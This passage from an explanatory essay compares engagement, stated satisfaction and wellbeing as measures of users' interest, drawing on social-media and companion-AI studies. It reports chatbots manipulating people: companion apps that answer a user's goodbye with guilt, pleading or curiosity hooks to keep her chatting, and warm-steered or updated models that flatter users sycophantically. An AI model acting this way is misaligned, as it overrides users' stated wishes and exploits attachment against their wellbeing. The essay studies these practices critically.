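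people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets how large a difference must be before it counts as more than luck, which at the 5% level means that a product with no effect would pass one time in twenty. The 0.84 adds enough room for a real effect of size d to pass 80% of the time. For d = 0.05, the answer is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,270 people in each group. The number rises quickly as the effect shrinks:

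| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

The Instagram experiment had unequal groups, which gave it about the same statistical power as an experiment with 6,100 people in each group, ignoring dropouts and statistical adjustments. That is slightly too few to reliably detect an effect even as large as 0.05, and the estimate was 0.041, so a borderline result was likely from the start.

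If a company runs a trial with 100 people in each group and finds no difference, the margin of error is still about 0.28 standard deviations either way. The result is therefore compatible with a harm several times larger than the effect of Facebook, or with a benefit as large as that of the average psychological intervention. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial of this size would detect it about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. Any statistically significant effect it reported would have to be at least 0.28, more than five times the true size. A small trial with no significant result is therefore almost no evidence that a product is harmless, and a small trial with a dramatic result may be equally weak evidence that it is harmful.

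Measuring people beforehand reduces the sample size needed. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score reduces it from 6,270 to about 3,200. Choosing an outcome closer to the product can reduce it much more. In the invented autoplay test, 50% of one group and 65% of the other said the next day that the time was worth it, and about 170 answers from each group would be enough to detect that difference. This number is small only because the difference is large. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 answers from each group.

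A platform with hundreds of millions of users can easily put 6,270 people in each group, but getting that many to fill in a questionnaire is harder. If only 2% reply, roughly the rate at which Kuaishou's viewers answer its one-tap prompt, the company must ask more than 300,000 people in each group. It also has to keep each person on the same version for weeks or months while its engineers want to change other things.

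### What users would pay to be rid of a product

Instead of using questionnaires, economists often ask how much money would persuade a person to go without a product. They infer that someone who wants $50 to give up an app for a month gets at least $50 of benefit from it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in this reasoning, which is that the payment measures how much better off she is than she would be without the app while everyone else still has it. If being the only one without it is miserable, she will want a high price to leave even if the app has made her life worse.

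In the summer of 2023, researchers ran two experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, one about TikTok and one about Instagram. Students stated the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. Under this method, a random draw determines the offer, and a student deactivates only if the offer is at least as high as her price. Naming a false price therefore can't get her a better offer, but it can make her miss one she would have wanted.

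The researchers then described a larger deactivation that would go ahead if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the respondent's university. They asked how much she would want to be paid to leave if the other participants had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they asked whether she would want to be paid, or would pay, to have every participant's account deactivated, including her own.

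| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when other participants are asked to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, including the respondent | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

In the notation of the paper, u(1, X) is a person's utility from using the app when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is her utility from not using it. The researchers set u(0, 0), a world where nobody uses it, at zero. Leaving out any price for the app, the two ways of valuing it are

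value to her, given that others use it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value to her of its existing at all = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

The difference between them is u(0, X), the value of being the one person who isn't on the app. For TikTok, the averages imply −$24 − $55 = −$79. On this reading, compared with a month in which nobody has TikTok, a month as the one person without it is $79 worse, and a month using it along with everyone else is $24 worse. So a student can use TikTok and wish it didn't exist without being irrational or weak-willed. The five friends with the tiresome weekend app are in the same position.

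As a measure of a user's interest, willingness to pay has much the same problem as retention. A company could make people demand more money to leave an app by making absence more unpleasant, without improving the app. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the green bubbles iPhones use for messages from Android phones may work this way.

The dollar figures are rough. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Students had to predict what a month with most of their university off the app would be like, which few can have experienced. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance of the large deactivation happening at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely were keener to have everyone leave. Some students might also have been expressing a general dislike of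 technology companies or of people staring at their phones. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with map apps, and the average student still wanted to be paid before everyone lost those, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain most of the result.

The finding also limits what withdrawal experiments can show. Someone who gives up Instagram for six weeks while her friends stay on it gets the relief of leaving but also misses out. An experiment could therefore find that people don't benefit from quitting on their own, even if they would all be better off without the platform. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ if many users left together.

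### Following people up after advice

The closest thing to a withdrawal experiment for chat assistants is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults, chosen to be representative, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the model about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they were.

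Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The figure was 62% among people who described their problem as very severe. Their wellbeing was no better than that of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, mood and general wellbeing into one score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about gardening. At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.04.

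This null result is more informative than one from a small trial because the margin of error makes an added benefit above 0.04 unlikely, assuming the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do. The researchers achieved this precision with 2,302 people partly by comparing each person's score with the same person's score at the start.

However, the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both groups talked to the same AI, so the trial compares personal advice with a chat about hobbies. It had no group that went without a conversation. The hobby chats also contained advice, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. The researchers screened out the few harmful replies before anyone saw them. A single conversation, like the father's evening with the concert recordings, may also be too small to change a general wellbeing score. If the advice led a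 man to book an appointment about his knee, asking about his progress with the knee would have been more likely to show the benefit.

The control group also shows that later endorsement can mislead without a comparison. When asked on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. But people in the control group who had followed advice about hobbies reported the same thing. A company that surveyed only the other groups would probably have concluded that its advice worked. Acting on almost any suggestion may do people good. Or, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, people who were already ready to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

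Harm is just as easy to misattribute. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants in each group had crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or had got clearly worse. The rates were much the same after conversations about hobbies, so advice on personal problems was probably not the cause. Without that comparison, a company might have blamed its chatbot's advice. The trial can't rule out that talking to an AI contributed, because every participant did so. The difficulty of attributing outcomes like these would also make it hard to train an assistant on them. If a user has 200 conversations in a month and loses her job in the third week, it would be almost impossible to tell from her score at the end which answers helped her.

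### When the product changes the standard

Wellbeing scores can return to where they started even when a person's life has changed. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people get used to improvements, so a short-term gain in wellbeing may not last. The implication for the user's interest depends on the theory of wellbeing. Suppose a man makes a close friend through an app, his life satisfaction rises from six to seven, and a year later it is six again. A hedonist might say the benefit has worn off, but he still has the friend. People also adapt to losses. Someone who has slept six hours a night for two years because of his phone may call his energy normal, having forgotten what eight hours felt like.

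A product can also change people's view of what counts as good use. Participants in the DeepMind trial rated their comfort with various uses of AI before and after the five days. On average, their acceptance rose by 0.74 points for sharing intimate information with AI, 0.47 for having friendships with it and 0.45 for seeking care from it. Every group talked to an AI, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. But if the change was real, it affects answers on the regret scale in the same trial. Suppose a woman told the model ten personal things during the week. At the start she would have considered four of them too intimate to share, but by the end she thinks this of only one. She reports little regret on the last day, partly because the conversations changed her standard.

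The trial may also have altered the alternatives to the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues report that people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. An assistant will compare better with a user's friends if using it has made the user more reluctant to talk to them.

Giving up a product can also change the standard by which people judge it. In the 2018 experiment, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook valued it less afterwards and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. That follows if people learned something during the month about their lives without it. But they may only have lost the habit, or dropped out of the conversations that had made Facebook worth opening, in which case the lower value is no more accurate than the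 higher one.

Researchers can at least detect such changes. They could ask users at the start how much time or disclosure would be too much, then later judge their use by both that answer and a new one. They could also randomly assign people to use a product or go without it for some months, then ask both groups to judge the same descriptions of other people's use. If both groups say that ninety minutes a night is too long, that judgment doesn't depend on the product's influence over its users.

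If the groups disagree, one of the standards has changed, though not necessarily for the worse. A man who thinks depression is shameful might tell an assistant about his own depression, find after a few weeks that he can talk about it, and then tell his brother. He has told both of them far too much by his old standard, but most people would trust his new standard.

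## Companion AI under all three definitions

Companion AI includes apps sold as friends or partners, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general-purpose assistants that people use in the same way. A man who tells an assistant about his depression before he tells his brother is using it as a companion. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a workshop that Stanford University organised with Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. General-purpose assistants were more common for this (68%) than dedicated companions (5%).

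### What brings in the money

Companion apps mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, sold premium extras. Advertising revenue depends on engagement and subscription revenue on retention, but neither depends directly on whether the user is less lonely.

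According to De Freitas and colleagues, many of these apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users over time. Long sessions combined with falling visits were the warning sign in Kleinberg and colleagues' session model. This pattern is not conclusive, because people also try a new kind of app out of curiosity and drop it for ordinary reasons.

### Replies to a goodbye

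Some users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives the company a signal that a video feed doesn't provide. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. Anything that keeps a user there after she says goodbye works against her stated wish.

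The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of the six apps. The companion tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wanted such replies. A model playing a jealous boyfriend, for example, may plead with the user because it is imitating similar characters in fiction.

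The researchers then tested the effects of these replies in two experiments. In one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting. In the other, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
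|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It is surprised she is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It needs her and exists only for her | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users repeated that they were leaving, while 43% replied with the politeness one owes a person. In a third experiment, people who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye, but no more likely to expect continuing to be fun.

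The curiosity hook is the most troubling result for a company that relies on the usual measures. It multiplied the time people spent after saying goodbye by six without making them more likely to say they would quit, so an A/B test on engagement and intended retention would favour it. People rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so the company could have found the problem by asking about manipulation. A single case does little harm because it takes only about 80 seconds, and the participants had said goodbye because the experiment told them to. It would matter more to someone who said goodnight to a companion at midnight every night and didn't get to sleep until one.

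### A trial with five degrees of warmth

Kirk and colleagues studied what happens over weeks when a chatbot behaves like someone who wants to be friends. They call this behaviour relationship-seeking, and it includes joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming to have had experiences, and telling users they matter.

They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal workings outsiders can alter. As it processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers trained a second list, v, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm, personal reply with a detached one. Adding v to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely:

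new activations = old activations + λv

The multiplier λ controls how warm the model is. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it cold and formal. The researchers could have instructed the model to be warm instead, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. In tests where simulated users asked for a change of manner, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

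The participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one session, 91% completed the last one. The researchers also decided at random whether each person discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks, so comparisons between these two studies are weaker than comparisons within them.

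After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. The "engaging" rating is a form of stated satisfaction rather than a measure of engagement, because the experiment fixed how much participants used the model. On average over the month, the versions with positive λ scored 7.4 points higher than those with negative λ for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but no higher for being helpful.

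The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions more. A developer who collected preferences only from first conversations, as preference training usually does, would overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold, but would still be right that people preferred the warm versions even at the end.

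Ratings peaked at a warmth level (λ) of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also used another model to score 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model scored the equivalent of 0.28, and scores trended upward over the period.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler can still feel drawn to a slot machine that no longer gives him much pleasure. Ratings measure liking, while return visits are closer to a measure of wanting, so a company that sees only return visits could mistake this gambler for a satisfied customer.

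Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. It grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster as λ increased. Over the same weeks, people's sense of being connected to the AI and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week overall. This score averaged 10.3 points higher with the warm versions but fell faster with them. By the end, people who had used the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

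The growth in sadness is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people are often sad on the last day of a course they wouldn't want to repeat. It also occurred among participants who had spent the month debating policy with a cold version. The gap between the warm and cold versions is better evidence because the study assigned participants to them at random.

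At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. This implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had talked to once, so politeness may explain a good part of the 44%. The moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got many, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

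Averages might conceal people in whom liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's trend:

| Over the month | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group, a rise from about 21% to 25%. For people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11, compared with people who had neither. "Dependency" is a strong word for this group, because the classification depends only on whether each line sloped up or down. Somebody whose liking slipped by a point or two counts the same as somebody who has come to dread the conversations and can't stop. The increase suggests a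 risk, and clinical questions about lost sleep or failed attempts to stop would show how serious it was.

### Four weeks later

The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (margin of error ±0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (range −0.02 to 0.10). For emotional health, that largely rules out an effect as large as the one people got from leaving Facebook. But everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all affected their emotional health.

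For that comparison, Kirk and colleagues had to rely on the people who had a single session. Participants who had talked about their feelings for four weeks were no better or worse off than this group, while those who had debated policy scored 0.09 higher. (The range given for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so there is probably an error.) The paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit therefore fits the emotional conversations better than the political ones. Within the trial, where participants were assigned at random, emotional conversations left people 0.06 worse off than political ones. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations did no damage but took time that could have gone to something better. Mood just after a conversation was 2.5 points higher with the warm versions, and this gain also shrank over the month.

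Raising λ also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants may have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them, and the experiments on sycophantic advice also found that agreement appeals to people. The participants were also ordinary adults whom researchers had paid to chat for a few minutes a day, and people who seek out a companion late at night may gain or lose more from it.

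### Experiments on loneliness

De Freitas has also studied whether companions relieve loneliness. In the Harvard Thinking podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, he reports that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, and that this happens again each day for a week. The loneliest people gain the most. But people don't start the next day any less lonely than they started the one before. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replies that relief which wears off overnight "suggests addictive technology". The pattern alone doesn't establish that, because the pleasure of a good dinner also wears off by the next day. What the conversation replaces matters more than how quickly the relief fades.

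Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 on most evenings. Half an hour with a companion AI lowers it to 4, and by the following evening it is 6 again. She used to phone a friend on bad evenings, and the friend would suggest lunch. Now she doesn't phone, the lunches stop, and after some months her usual rating is 7. Each conversation still lowers her rating by two points. If the company only compares her ratings before and after each session, it will find the same benefit even though she has become lonelier.

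Comparing companion AI with human contact is therefore more useful. In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Sam improved mood more than the diary did, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. They were also the most likely to continue after the study, so voluntary use and loneliness scores both favoured texting a person. The result may not apply to people who have no fellow student to text, and the researchers say that isolated older adults could benefit more from a chatbot.

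*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the largest trial, an experiment from the research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults. Half of them held personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, and the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. This is the clearest experimental case of stated satisfaction and wellbeing scores giving opposite results. Osmonbekov reports only the directions of the differences, which may be small, because a trial with about 6,200 people in each group can detect differences of around 0.05 standard deviations. The chatbot group was also following an assignment, and some may have given up an evening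 with friends to complete it, which they might not have done by choice.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, OpenAI and MIT researchers (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 330 people in each text or voice group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations, according to the formula for sample sizes. It therefore provides good evidence against a dramatic effect of the engaging voice, but little evidence for or against one the size of Facebook's.

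AI may displace other people even when it isn't used for companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most used them mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the other (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people could use AI again, and was if anything larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). New habits could explain that, but with p-values of this size, chance is also a plausible explanation. If the effect is real, a companion's warmth is only part of the issue, because people who ask AI how to phrase an email have one less reason to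 talk to a colleague.

### Surveys of people who already use companions

Most people who rely on AI companions started using them on their own, outside any experiment. Surveys can reach these users, whom experiments have mostly missed, but survey data can't easily separate the effects of companions from the traits of the people who use them.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a Stanford study of Character.AI users, found that heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. But people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot to them. After the research was published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a Stanford HAI news item, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), highlighted users with few social contacts. The word "worsen" in its title implies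 causation, which the study's design can't establish.

Asking users why they use a chatbot can also miss companionship. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), fewer than 12% of users in the study gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but half described them with words such as friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the conversations the researchers examined involved emotional or social support. A company that surveyed its users about their main purpose would conclude that they used its product for entertainment.

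Following the same people over time helps somewhat in telling whether chatbots make people lonely or loneliness leads people to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 2026 paper by the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, covers more than 2,000 adults in four countries over twelve months. People who increased their social use of chatbots were lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and steadier measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence is therefore somewhat better that loneliness leads people to chatbots than the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

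*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the start tended to be more involved a year later, and that later involvement was associated with lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the start. Through this route, a person who began one standard deviation more involved would score only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. Less time with people in person accounted for much of the association between later chatbot use and wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and wellbeing. Somebody who became depressed during the year might have seen fewer people, talked more to a chatbot and reported lower wellbeing without the chatbot having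 caused any of it. The loss of 63% of participants before the second survey could also have biased the results, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe.

Three quarters of the people who returned for the second survey were still using the chatbots. Those who had used them more intensively were more likely to have stayed, but those who used them mainly for companionship were not. If users stayed mostly because a companion met their need for company, one would expect people seeking companionship to be more likely to stay.

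### What users say in its defence

A hypothetical 78-year-old widower talks to an AI companion for half an hour each evening. His daughter lives abroad and his two closest friends are dead. He knows the companion is software, and he has thought about whether to stop. He says it gets him through the worst part of the day and that he would recommend it to someone in his position. His loneliness score is as high as it was last year. A researcher relying on that score would record no benefit, but the widower might well have been lonelier without the conversations. The companion does very well on reflective endorsement.

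Real users make similar arguments. *AI Companions* lists possible benefits including support for people with few other options, low-stakes practice in social skills and a safe place to explore one's identity. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. Some had positive outcomes, some neutral and some negative, and the paper argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. Interviews can show that some people endorse these relationships on reflection, and why, but not how common this is, particularly when the interviewees are people who have stayed in the relationship.

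Users have also publicly defended companions when companies took them away. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some describing the change as losing a friend, so OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again within days. De Freitas and colleagues recount that Replika users had reported something like grief when their app removed erotic role-play. Kirk and colleagues cite other reports of distress over outages and changes to companion services, including *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners.

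These protests are better evidence of users' interests than another hour of chatting would be, because people made them when they were no longer using the model and gave reasons. But they were comparing the old model with its replacement in the first days after losing it. People who were glad to see it go, or hadn't noticed, had no reason to protest. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered people too much, so some of what users missed may have been bad for them. Some users missed the model for reasons unrelated to companionship, such as the way it wrote.

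Like the payments that students wanted for giving up TikTok, the protests show that the product is hard to leave, but not whether people are better off for having it. Parfit's addict would also protest if somebody took away his supply, though he would rather never have started. A company could therefore ask users of companions whether they are glad they began, and whether they would advise a friend in the same situation to do so. It would learn more by asking again after some weeks without the companion. The widower would probably say yes to both questions. Another user might say that she couldn't bear to lose her companion but would warn her sister against getting one, even though her messages, subscription and ratings could look the same as his.

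### Whether attachment is a harm

Being sad to lose something doesn't by itself mean it was bad for you. A widow's grief, for example, doesn't show that her marriage harmed her. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that in good relationships the early excitement fades while attachment deepens. They think the AI case differs because attachment grew as the feeling of being understood declined. That is a reasonable criterion, though a defender of companions could answer that four weeks is a short time and that people still felt much better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones.

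Whether attachment is part of a person's good depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would count the pleasure of the evenings, minus the sadness of parting and whatever pleasure other company would have given. For a desire theorist, it depends on what the person wants. The widower gets what he wants if that is conversation at nine in the evening. But feeling loved doesn't satisfy a desire to be loved, just as the experience of having written a novel in Nozick's machine doesn't satisfy a desire to write one. In the podcast, the psychologist Anat Perry says that people value empathy because it takes the giver time and effort, and that they value identical responses less if they believe ChatGPT wrote them. The warm versions in the trial raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points out of 100. If that belief is false, part of the attachment rests on a mistake, and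 an informed-desire theorist would discount that part.

Friendship appears on most objective lists, and on the usual account it involves giving as well as receiving. The students in the texting study got more expressions of empathy from Sam than from their human partners, but they were more likely to return care to a human. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". On this view, a companion can be good for someone without being a friend, as a diary or a favourite radio programme can. The danger is that the user will mistake it for a friend and let real friendships lapse.

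Under all of these theories, attachment isn't harmful by itself but can make other effects bigger. If a companion does someone good, attachment keeps her coming back. If it replaces her friends, attachment makes that harder to undo and gives the company power over her when it raises its price or changes the model. A very good companion and a very bad one can both produce high attachment, so a company shouldn't treat it as success or as proof of harm without finding out what else has happened in the user's life.

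### Findings under each definition

| Definition | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A curiosity hook after a goodbye kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16 (De Freitas and colleagues) | Experiment |
| Engagement (retention) | Warm versions raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points (Kirk and colleagues) | Experiment, intentions only |
| Engagement (retention) | Intensive users were more likely to stay for a year; those mainly seeking companionship were not (Zhang and colleagues) | Correlation |
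| Stated satisfaction | Warm versions led by 11 points on engagingness at first and by 4 after twenty sessions, with no lead on helpfulness (Kirk and colleagues) | Experiment |
| Reflective wellbeing (endorsement) | Some people in relationships with AI report good outcomes, others neutral or bad ones (*The AI Amplifier Effect*) | Interviews with 30 users |
| Reflective wellbeing (score) | Warm and cold versions did not differ detectably after four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Experiment |
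| Reflective wellbeing (score) | Two weeks with a chatbot did not reduce loneliness, while texting a fellow student did (UBC News) | Experiment |
| Reflective wellbeing (score) | Four weeks of personal conversations left people lonelier and less satisfied with life than ordinary life did (Osmonbekov) | Experiment, press account |
| Reflective wellbeing (score) | Two weeks without AI assistants left people less lonely, though most had used them for productivity (Zhao and colleagues) | Experiment |
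| Reflective wellbeing (score) | Continued involvement with companions went with very slightly lower wellbeing (Zhang and colleagues) | Correlation |

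## Why the measures disagree: a poor measure, a commercial motive, or no agreed target

In the French trial of personal conversations with chatbots, people enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier. A critic might say that chatbot companies profit from lonely people, while an engineer might say that loneliness is hard to measure. If both are right, the remedy would have to include both a business model that gives companies a reason to act on survey answers and a better survey that helps them tell which conversations did the harm.

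### Four explanations and a test

A product can fall short of its users' interests for at least four reasons:

- The company's measure is poor and misses something that users could easily have reported.
- The company profits from the gap. It knows that another design would be better for users, or could cheaply find out, but earns more from the present one.
- The company optimises too hard for a proxy that used to work.
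- People disagree about what the user's interest is, even when they have the same facts.

AI researchers call it a specification failure when a system successfully pursues its stated objective but that objective isn't what anyone wanted. Poor measures and over-optimised proxies both cause such failures, and an invented library of 1,000 videos shows how they differ. For 990 of the videos, people watch longer when the video is better. The other ten promise a revelation that never comes, and people watch them longest but get nothing from them. If a service recommends the 500 videos with the longest watch time, 2% are duds. If it recommends the top 20, half are duds, and if it recommends the top ten, all are. Watch time is a good guide across most of the library and fails only when the service selects the extremes. Video makers will also notice what the service recommends and make more of it.

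A thought experiment can help separate the explanations. The first step removes the commercial motive: a charity with secure funding takes over the product, keeps everything the company knew, and sincerely wants to serve the users. In the second step, the charity can also measure engagement, stated satisfaction and reflective wellbeing perfectly, including what each would have been if the user had done something else. In the third, it optimises gently, by choosing among a few ordinary designs instead of searching millions of possibilities for the highest score. If a gap between the measures closes at one of these steps, that step points to its explanation. A gap that remains after all three comes from disagreement about the target.

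The charity needs to optimise gently even with perfect measurement, because an accurate wellbeing score is still a proxy for a user's interest. An assistant that tried hard to raise life satisfaction might find it easiest to persuade people to expect less from life. Their answers would be sincere, but few of their friends would think the assistant had helped them.

Fixing a disagreement between measures may require changing something other than what first caused it. A charity that ranked videos by clicks would also promote clickbait, so clickbait can spread without a profit motive. But a particular company may have kept ranking by clicks because they brought in money. Finding out whether it did requires evidence of what the company knew and why it acted as it did.

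### Applying the test to four cases

For clickbait, better measurement removes nearly all of the disagreement between engagement and the other two measures. A person who clicked on a misleading title could say within a minute that it had misled her, and she would say the same a month later. No theory of wellbeing implies that the click was good for her.

Unwanted political posts are almost as simple a case. In the Twitter audit, people wanted a smaller share of the political posts in the engagement feed than of those in the chronological feed. A charity with no commercial motive might well have shown them the same posts if it ranked by expected replies. With a perfect measure of what each person wanted, it could leave out the unwanted posts. Some cases would still be hard even with that measure. A man might say he doesn't want any angry posts but spend an hour each night arguing under them,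 so his own wants conflict. A woman who never reads her political opponents may be a worse-informed voter, but that mostly concerns what she owes other people, not her own interest.

The man who sent his girlfriend an angry message on an assistant's advice regretted it after learning that she hadn't known partners were invited to the party. His values didn't change during that month, and if he had known this on the evening of the party, he would have wanted different advice. A developer who could measure how people later judged such advice would train the assistant to suggest asking her first. Weaker optimisation would also help, because strong training had turned a 60% preference among raters into almost a rule.

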